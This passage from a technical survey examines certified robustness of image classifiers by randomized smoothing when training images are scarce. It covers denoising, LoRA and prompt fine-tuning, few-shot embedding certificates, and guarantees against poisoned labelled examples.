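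On CIFAR-10, FT-CADIS certified 54.5% at radius 0.75, nearly 6 points more than the ViT fine-tuned on all denoised images, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 2.5 points lower. An ablation on 1,000 test images at σ = 1.00 separates the two losses:

| Fine-tuning | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All denoised images, no second loss | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| All denoised images, with second loss | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
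| Selected images, with second loss (FT-CADIS) | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
| Second loss applied to every image | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Most of the gain at large radii comes from the second loss. Selecting images for the first loss raises certified accuracy by about 2 points at radius 1.5, which is within the margin of error, and lowers it by 4 points at radius 0. The check matters far more for the second loss. Without it, certified accuracy stays close to 10% at every radius, as it would if the classifier gave every image the same label.

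The CIFAR-10 experiments used all 50,000 training images and the ImageNet experiments all 1.28 million. With only 500 images, the check might stop working, because FT-CADIS repeats it throughout training with the current classifier, and a classifier that has memorized 500 images may label even the invented objects "correctly". One remedy would be to use the original classifier for every check. On full CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 54.0% to 49.0% but raised accuracy on unaltered images from 87.9% to 91.1%, so the safer version is still usable.

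### When the denoised image is slightly wrong

Even when denoising preserves the object in an image, the result differs from the photographs the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* traces the difference to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. The model subtracts this estimate, so its output equals the clean image plus the estimate's error multiplied by the noise level σ. Even if the error stayed the same size, more noise would move the output further from the clean image.

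The proposed repair trains the classifier on denoised images whose noise was chosen to raise its loss. The program adds random noise to a training image, denoises the result and computes the classifier's loss. It then adjusts the noise slightly in the direction that raises this loss, denoises again, and trains the classifier on the resulting image. The diffusion model stays unchanged. One adjustment of the noise per image was enough for the main experiments.

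For CIFAR-10, the researchers used a small ResNet-110 and certified 500 test images:

| Classifier behind the diffusion model | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuned with random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned with the worst noise found | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning provided most of the improvement, and the search for bad noise added 4 to 6 points at radii of 0.5 and above. On ImageNet the search added 1 to 7 points, but the test used only 100 images, so the margin of error is about 10 points.

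The paper also reports higher average certified radii, but these averages appear to leave out the images that the classifier gets wrong, so they can't be compared with averages that count each error as zero. At σ = 0.50, the published curve for the classifier without fine-tuning implies an average of about 0.50 over all test images, while the paper gives 0.80. Dividing 0.50 by 0.62, the fraction of images that the classifier gets right, gives almost exactly 0.80.

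The paper doesn't test the repair on a reduced training set. Searching for bad noise produces more varied training examples from each picture, which might help when there are only 500 images. But like the noisy copies in ordinary noise training, these examples are all variations on the same 500 objects.

### Denoising inside the classifier

Running two large networks on every noisy copy is slow. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to do both jobs. During pretraining, the network learns without labels to turn an image into a representation, a list of numbers that summarizes it.

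The pretraining program makes two noisy versions of a clean image by adding the same noise pattern in slightly different amounts. The network learns to give both versions nearly the same representation and to give other images different ones. Over many steps, this links heavily noisy versions to lightly noisy ones and finally to the clean image. A second loss does the same for two crops or recolourings of a clean image, which keeps the representations informative about content. The network then learns the classes from labelled noisy images, separately for each σ.

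On CIFAR-10 it certified 73.4%, 61.4%, 48.0% and 39.2% at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, the standard version took 6 seconds to certify one image with 10,000 noise draws, while diffusion denoised smoothing took almost 4 minutes. The next table compares a deeper version with the two methods that use a diffusion model. Each entry is the best result from several noise levels.

| Method, ImageNet | Images from outside ImageNet | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
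|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | yes, for the classifier | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| FT-CADIS | yes, for the classifier | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 |
| Contrastive denoising, deeper version | no | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |

The network trained only on ImageNet is 7 points behind diffusion denoised smoothing at radius 0.5 but slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. This comparison is rough because the models differ in size and were evaluated on different test images. It suggests that photographs from outside ImageNet help mainly at small radii, where results depend most on how many images the classifier recognizes at all.

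Because the pretraining needs no labels, this method could suit a hospital with a large archive and few annotations. Lei and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained a single linear layer on labelled clean images, which gives some indication of how much the representations already contain. On CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly labelled 88% of clean images and 72%, 66% and 51% of noisy ones at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, although the layer had never trained on noise. The noisy results are accuracies on single noisy copies, not certified accuracies, and the layer had all the training labels. The natural next experiment would be fine-tuning with few labels, which Lei and colleagues do not report.

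The method helps less when images are scarce. The CIFAR-10 pretraining ran for 300,000 steps with 2,048 images each, or about 12,000 passes through the 50,000 images. With only 500 images, the network could learn to tell them apart without learning what images of the same class have in common.

### Why train only a few weights?

An alternative is to leave a large pretrained model almost unchanged and train a small addition. On ImageNet, FT-CADIS does this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the network multiplies its input by a large matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer multiplies its input by W + BA.

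In FT-CADIS, W has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. B (768 × 4) and A (4 × 768) together have 6,144, about 1% as many. The method adapts two matrices like W in each of 12 layers, which takes about 147,000 trained parameters. It also trains the final layer, which has 769,000 parameters because ImageNet has a thousand classes. Together these make up the 0.9 million trained parameters that the paper reports, out of 87 million. With ten classes, the number of trained parameters would be about 155,000.

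Training only a small number of weights doesn't by itself prevent overfitting. Even 155,000 trained weights are more than enough to memorize 500 images. The final layer alone would be enough, since a linear classifier with 768 inputs can generally split 500 points into any two classes.

The more important safeguard is that LoRA limits what training can change. B starts at zero, so the adapted network begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one, with features it learned from millions of pictures. All the training images also share the same small correction, so training can strengthen a feature that survives noise but has little room to build a new detector for one particular photograph. On the full ImageNet training set, this restriction barely reduced the average certified radius at σ = 0.50, which was 1.001 with LoRA and 1.013 when all weights could change. Measuring how much the restriction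 helps when images are scarce would require an experiment with fewer images, which the paper doesn't include.

*Certified PEFTSmoothing* uses parameter-efficient fine-tuning without a denoiser, so the small set of added parameters has to compensate for the noise that a diffusion model would otherwise remove. This is harder to learn from a few images, but it doesn't require a diffusion model trained on the right kind of image.

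### Learning a prompt from a few images

Vision-language models allow an even smaller addition. CLIP, the best known, has one network for images and another for text. Both produce lists of numbers of the same length, and training on captioned pictures from the internet has made a picture's list resemble its caption's. To classify a picture, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "a picture of a ship", and picks the prompt whose list best matches the picture's. This requires no training images of the classes.

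A prompt can consist of learned vectors instead of real words. Training adjusts the numbers in these vectors so that the correct prompt scores highest more often. A prompt of four vectors with 512 numbers each has 2,048 trained numbers, about 1% of the ten-class LoRA total. PromptSmooth (2024) learns prompts from a few images so that medical vision-language models can classify noisy scans.

Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* that changing the text prompt doesn't change the list of numbers CLIP computes for an image. This limits how much a prompt can repair. It also lets them store the lists for all noisy copies of an image and reuse them for each new prompt, which made certification on ImageNet 46 times as fast for one CLIP model.

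The same property limits what a learned text prompt can do. If noise makes scans of benign and malignant tissue produce the same lists, no wording can separate them. A prompt can only move the boundary between lists that still differ, so it is the safest addition for someone with ten scans but also the least powerful. Storing the lists means that trying thousands of prompts takes little compute, but picking the best one using ten scans can lead to overfitting.

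### Copying a certified classifier

A new network (the student) can learn from an existing certified classifier (the teacher) trained for the same classes. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022), both networks receive the same noisy images, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities.

If the teacher gives the correct class a high probability on noisy copies of an input, and the student's probability is close to the teacher's, then the student's probability is also high. A high vote share for the correct class produces a large certified radius, but the student must still be certified separately from the teacher.

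On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, a student network called RegNetX certified 69.6% at radius 0.25 and 47.3% at radius 0.75, slightly better than its teacher's 68.3% and 46.3%. The same network certified 66.8% and 44.5% when trained directly with SmoothMix, the method used to train the teacher. Training with the teacher was about eight times as fast on average.

Vaishnavi and colleagues wanted to save computing time, and they trained their student models on all of CIFAR-10. The loss uses no labels, so unlabelled images would also work. The teacher's probabilities also carry more information than labels, as the logits do in *DE-CROP*. But anyone who has the teacher already has a certified classifier for those classes and could use it directly. Copying the teacher is worthwhile when it is too large or slow for the device that must run it. Copying cannot help with a class that no teacher was trained to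 recognise.

### Images the denoiser has never seen

In the diffusion model experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the denoiser was always trained on the training set of the benchmark used to test it. Someone with 500 scans would usually have to use a denoiser trained on other images, which theory suggests is riskier at high noise levels.

A denoiser trained to minimize the squared error combines what it sees with what it expects. Consider a single feature of the image, such as the brightness of one small region compared with its surroundings. Suppose that in the denoiser's training images this feature varies around 0 with a standard deviation of s = 0.1, following a normal distribution. The best estimate from a noisy measurement is then the measurement times s²/(s² + σ²). Now a scan arrives with a lesion, where the true value is 0.3. On average, the denoised image shows:

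| Noise on this feature | Denoiser trained on other images (s = 0.1) | Denoiser that expects such lesions (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| σ = 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

With little noise, both denoisers leave the lesion visible. At σ = 0.25, the one whose training data rarely included anything similar removes almost nine tenths of it. At σ = 1.00, the noise hides the lesion so well that training on similar images barely helps. Real denoisers use many features and can do better, but they also have to rely on patterns learned in training when the noise is strong.

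If the denoiser erases the lesion from nearly every noisy copy, the scan gets a large certified radius for a wrong diagnosis.

The noise level at which denoising breaks down also depends on how varied the images are. On MNIST at σ = 1.00, diffusion denoised smoothing without fine-tuning certified 80% of digits at radius 2.25. On CIFAR-10 with the same noise and a ResNet-110, it certified only 39% of images even at radius 0. Digits vary less, so the denoiser can guess what the noise hides. Standardized photographs of a factory part may be closer to digits than to CIFAR-10 images in this respect, if the denoiser was trained on images of such parts.

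### Test images in the pretraining data

Large web datasets may contain a benchmark's test images. A classifier that has seen a test image during pretraining could recognize it more reliably under noise, and the certified accuracy would then overstate how well the system works on new images. The ImageNet classifier in FT-CADIS was pretrained on two billion captioned web images, so some overlap is plausible. Neither that paper nor the one by Carlini and colleagues reports a search for duplicates.

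On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet had seen no outside images, yet its certified accuracy was within 3 points of the fine-tuned ViT's at every radius from 0.25 up. Any advantage from overlap is therefore probably no larger than 3 points. The classifier from Lei and colleagues allows a similar comparison on ImageNet, but it trailed by 7 points at radius 0.5, so overlap could have a larger effect there.

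### Where the missing images have to come from

Pretraining moves the need for data to whoever trains the large model, so it helps only if they had the right images. In *DE-CROP*'s setting, the provider has 50,000 such images and could train one diffusion model for all clients. The results of Carlini and colleagues show that this would nearly remove the client's problem, at least at small radii, but the model might reproduce some of the provider's private images.

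A hospital that treats a rare disease has no such provider. It can start with a medical or public model that has already learned general features of tissue, lighting and shapes, then train a prompt or a small adapter on its own scans. This should work better than training from scratch on 500 scans, because the model doesn't have to learn its features from those scans. But the experiments with diffusion models and contrastive denoising don't measure how much better, since none of them reduces the number of local images or uses a denoiser from a different field. If a factory has a new kind of defect, the denoiser may remove the defect as noise.

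All of these users also need their own labelled images to measure certified accuracy, and pretraining doesn't supply them. With 50 test scans of the disease and a certified accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points. FT-CADIS and the search for bad noise each added only a few points to ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, far less than that margin, so the hospital could hardly tell whether either one helps on its scans.

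## What can be certified when a new class has only one or five labelled examples?

In few-shot classification, a user defines new classes after all training has finished, often with one or five labelled examples each. The user starts with an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder has been trained on many images of other classes to place images of the same class close together. To add a class, the user averages the embeddings of its labelled examples to get the class's prototype. A new image gets the class of the nearest prototype. Unlike learning a prompt from a few images, adding a class this way changes no weights, so the encoder can't memorize the examples, but they may still represent their class badly.

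### Averaging embeddings instead of counting votes

The standard smoothing certificate needs a class label for each noisy copy, whereas an encoder returns a point in space. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, derived a certificate for the point itself. It requires every embedding to have length 1, and it takes four steps:

1. Compute the prototypes from the labelled examples, without noise.
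2. Make noisy copies of the test image at noise level σ, and average their embeddings. Call the average g.
3. Find the prototype nearest to g, c₁, and the next nearest, c₂. Compute the distance γ from g to the boundary between them, where both prototypes are equally far away.
4. Divide γ by L = √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. The result is the certified radius.

L is the Lipschitz constant of g, the most that g can change per unit of change in the image. The proof uses only the noise along the direction of the image's change, which has average size σ√(2/π). Because every embedding has length 1, L is at most this average size divided by σ². The bound therefore doesn't depend on the number of pixels in the image or the number of dimensions in the embedding.

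The distance to the boundary is

γ = (‖c₂ − g‖² − ‖c₁ − g‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖).

Suppose g is 0.6 from the "cat" prototype and 1.0 from the "dog" prototype, and the prototypes are 1.2 apart. Then γ = (1.00 − 0.36)/2.4, or about 0.27. With σ = 1, the certified radius is 0.27/0.80, or about 0.33.

Pautov and colleagues give the correct formula in the theorem of the published paper, but their preprint mistakenly squares the denominator, which would double the radius for prototypes 0.5 apart. The method also considers only the two nearest prototypes, and with three or more classes a different boundary can be closer. If a "fox" prototype in the example were 1.05 from g and 1.5 from the cat prototype, the boundary between cat and fox would be only 0.25 from g, and the valid radius would be 0.31. Taking the smallest γ over all other classes fixes this.

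The program can only estimate g from a finite number of noise draws. The distance from the estimated g to a prototype is slightly too large on average, because the leftover noise adds length. Pautov and colleagues avoid this by computing two independent estimates of g, subtracting the prototype from each, and taking the inner product of the two differences, which equals the true squared distance on average. They also calculate the error probability of the whole procedure. With five classes and α = 0.001 for each confidence interval, it is about 0.6%, six times that of a standard certificate with the same α.

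### Votes can certify a larger radius

Standard smoothing can be applied here, although Pautov and colleagues present this as hard to do. Once the prototypes are fixed, the nearest-prototype rule is an ordinary classifier that gives each noisy copy a label, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies without changes.

Suppose there are two prototypes at opposite points, and 90% of the noisy copies land exactly on the right one and 10% on the other. The average g then has γ = 0.8, which certifies a radius of 1.00σ, while the vote certifies 1.28σ. With 99% on the right prototype, the radii are 1.23σ and 2.33σ. The embedding certificate gives a smaller radius because it assumes that g always changes at its maximum rate. In the one-shot case γ can't exceed 1, so the embedding certificate's radius can't exceed 1.25σ.

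The average does better when most noisy copies fall slightly on the wrong side of the boundary and the rest fall far on the right side. Pautov and colleagues don't compare the two methods, so it is unclear which case is more common for real encoders.

A method can also keep the average and still get the larger radius by treating an embedding's position along the line between two prototypes as a fractional vote. For one-shot prototypes, this gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2), which is never smaller than γ/L. In the cat example, it raises the radius only from 0.33 to 0.34, but for γ = 0.8 it gives the full 1.28σ.

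The same kind of certificate is useful outside image recognition. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2024) applies smoothing to voice recordings in systems that compare a new recording's embedding with those of enrolled speakers.

### One example against five

Pautov and colleagues tested their certificate on three datasets, each of which reserves some classes for testing:

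- CUB-200-2011 has photographs of 200 bird species. The encoder learned from 5,864 images of 100 species, and the other 100 supplied the new classes.
- CIFAR-FS is made from CIFAR-100, with 64 classes for training and 20 for testing.
- *mini*ImageNet has 64 training classes and 20 test classes, with 600 images of 84 × 84 pixels in each.

The encoder was a small network with four convolutional layers and a 512-dimensional embedding. During training, each image had a 0.3 probability of receiving added noise with σ = 1. This improved both robustness and accuracy on unattacked images.

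On *mini*ImageNet, the encoder was trained on 38,400 images, while five new classes add only 5 images with one example each, or 25 with five. Comparing the two cases therefore shows the effect of having few examples of a class when images of other classes are plentiful. Pautov and colleagues also appear to have trained separate encoders for the one-shot and five-shot tasks, so the difference in results may not come entirely from the prototypes.

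They plotted certified accuracy against radius for several noise levels, with σ = 1.0 as the default, but published no table of these values. The only exact figures that compare one and five examples are the shares of test images on which the procedure abstained because even 500,000 noise draws could not settle which prototype was nearest (α = 0.001):

| Dataset | One example per class | Five examples per class |
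|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-FS | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| *mini*ImageNet | 2.2% | 2.9% |

These figures provide little evidence about the value of extra examples. With 500 test images per dataset, the CIFAR-FS difference is 6 images, which could easily be due to chance. Most images needed fewer than 10,000 noise draws, so the number of draws is not the limiting factor here.

### A valid certificate around a misplaced boundary

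The certificate treats the prototypes as fixed, so it stays valid however unrepresentative the labelled examples are. An unusual example moves both the prototype and the class boundary, which makes some certified radii larger and others smaller, and causes some images to be misclassified.

Imagine a line through embedding space on which cats are centred at 0 and dogs at 1, so the boundary should be at 0.5. The only labelled cat happens to lie at 0.3 and the only labelled dog at 1.1, which puts the boundary at 0.7. With σ = 1, two test images fare as follows:

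| Test image | Boundary at 0.7 (one example each) | Boundary at 0.5 (many examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat at 0.2 | "cat", radius 0.63 | "cat", radius 0.38 |
| Dog at 0.62 | "cat", radius 0.10 | "dog", radius 0.15 |

More examples correct the dog's label but shrink the cat's radius by two fifths. Judging by the cat alone, extra examples would seem to reduce robustness. If single examples scatter around their class centre with a standard deviation of 0.3 along this line, the boundary is typically off by 0.21 with one example per class and 0.09 with five.

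Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a prototype's errors in directions that don't distinguish the classes tend to reduce the certified radius. A prototype built from one photograph includes that photograph's peculiarities, such as its background, so the boundary tilts to separate those as well as the classes. Averaging over more examples removes these peculiarities.

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose the embeddings of two images have an average inner product of 0.5 if they show the same class and 0.1 if they don't, and that noise reduces a test image's inner products to 0.8 of these values. The numerator in the formula for γ then averages 0.64 for any number of examples, but the prototypes move closer together as the peculiarities average out:

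| Examples per class | Distance between prototypes | γ | Radius at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Under these assumptions, going from one example to five raises the typical radius by a third, and adding any number of further examples could raise it by at most another eighth. By contrast, Prach and Lampert found that when a classifier is trained from scratch, each doubling of the data gives roughly the same gain. With a fixed encoder, the remaining limit is how well it separates the new classes under noise, which depends on the images it was trained on. The inner products here are invented, but a user can measure them for a real encoder with a few labelled images per class.

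All three benchmarks take their new classes from the same collection as the training classes, so an encoder trained on 100 bird species only has to separate other birds. An encoder trained on everyday photographs would probably give medical scans of the same class less similar embeddings, which would lower the values in every row of the table.

### When someone alters the labelled examples

The certificate by Pautov and colleagues covers changes to the test image but not to the labelled examples. With one example per class, anyone who can replace that image controls the prototype. The threat is realistic if the user downloads the examples from the internet, and the change can be too faint to notice.

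*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) certifies predictions against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the labelled examples. Its classifier measures the distance from the test image's embedding to each of the K labelled examples of a class, drops the largest and smallest few, and averages the rest. It predicts the class with the smallest average. It can drop at most ⌊(K − 1)/2⌋ distances from each end, and the guarantee covers at most that many altered examples per class, which is none with one example, two with five, and four with ten. The attacker may change those examples in any way. Suppose the five distances to "cat" are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and those to "dog" are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Dropping two from each end leaves the medians, 0.6 and 1.1. Altering two examples of each class can raise the first to at most 0.8 and lower the second to at least 0.9, so the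 prediction stays "cat".

Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, added the class names to this method. Their classifier, LeFCert, uses CLIP and also measures how close the test image is to a caption such as "a photo of a dog". The table gives certified accuracy for five classes with ten labelled examples each, by the total number of altered examples:

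| Dataset and method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, FCert | 85% | 80% | 72% | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert | 99% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 0% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, FCert | 88% | 82% | 76% | 64% | 49% | 0% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, LeFCert | 99% | 96% | 93% | 85% | 71% | 0% |

The captions help because the attacker can't alter them. But a classifier that used only the captions would need no labelled examples, so nobody could poison it. Lai and colleagues leave this classifier out of their main comparison, which makes it hard to tell how much the labelled examples contribute.

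A second version, LeFCert-L, limits each altered example to an ℓ2 change of 0.1 and uses the Lipschitz bound from Pautov and colleagues. At σ = 1, such a change moves an embedding by at most 0.08, so some predictions remain unchanged even when more than four examples are altered. With a diffusion model as denoiser, LeFCert-L certified 62% of *tiered*ImageNet test images against five altered examples and 28% against nine. The test used only 50 images, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The denoiser was trained on ImageNet, the source of *tiered*ImageNet, so its training data probably included the "new" classes.

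None of these guarantees covers an attacker who alters both the test image and the labelled examples. Wang and colleagues suggest combining FCert with certificates for the test image as future work. With a smoothed encoder, one way to do this would be to widen FCert's bounds. A change of length r to the test image changes its distance to each labelled example by at most Lr, so the prediction is safe if the gap between the two bounds exceeds 2Lr. In the example with five cats and five dogs, the gap is 0.1 when two examples of each class are altered, which would give a certified radius of about 0.06 at σ = 1.
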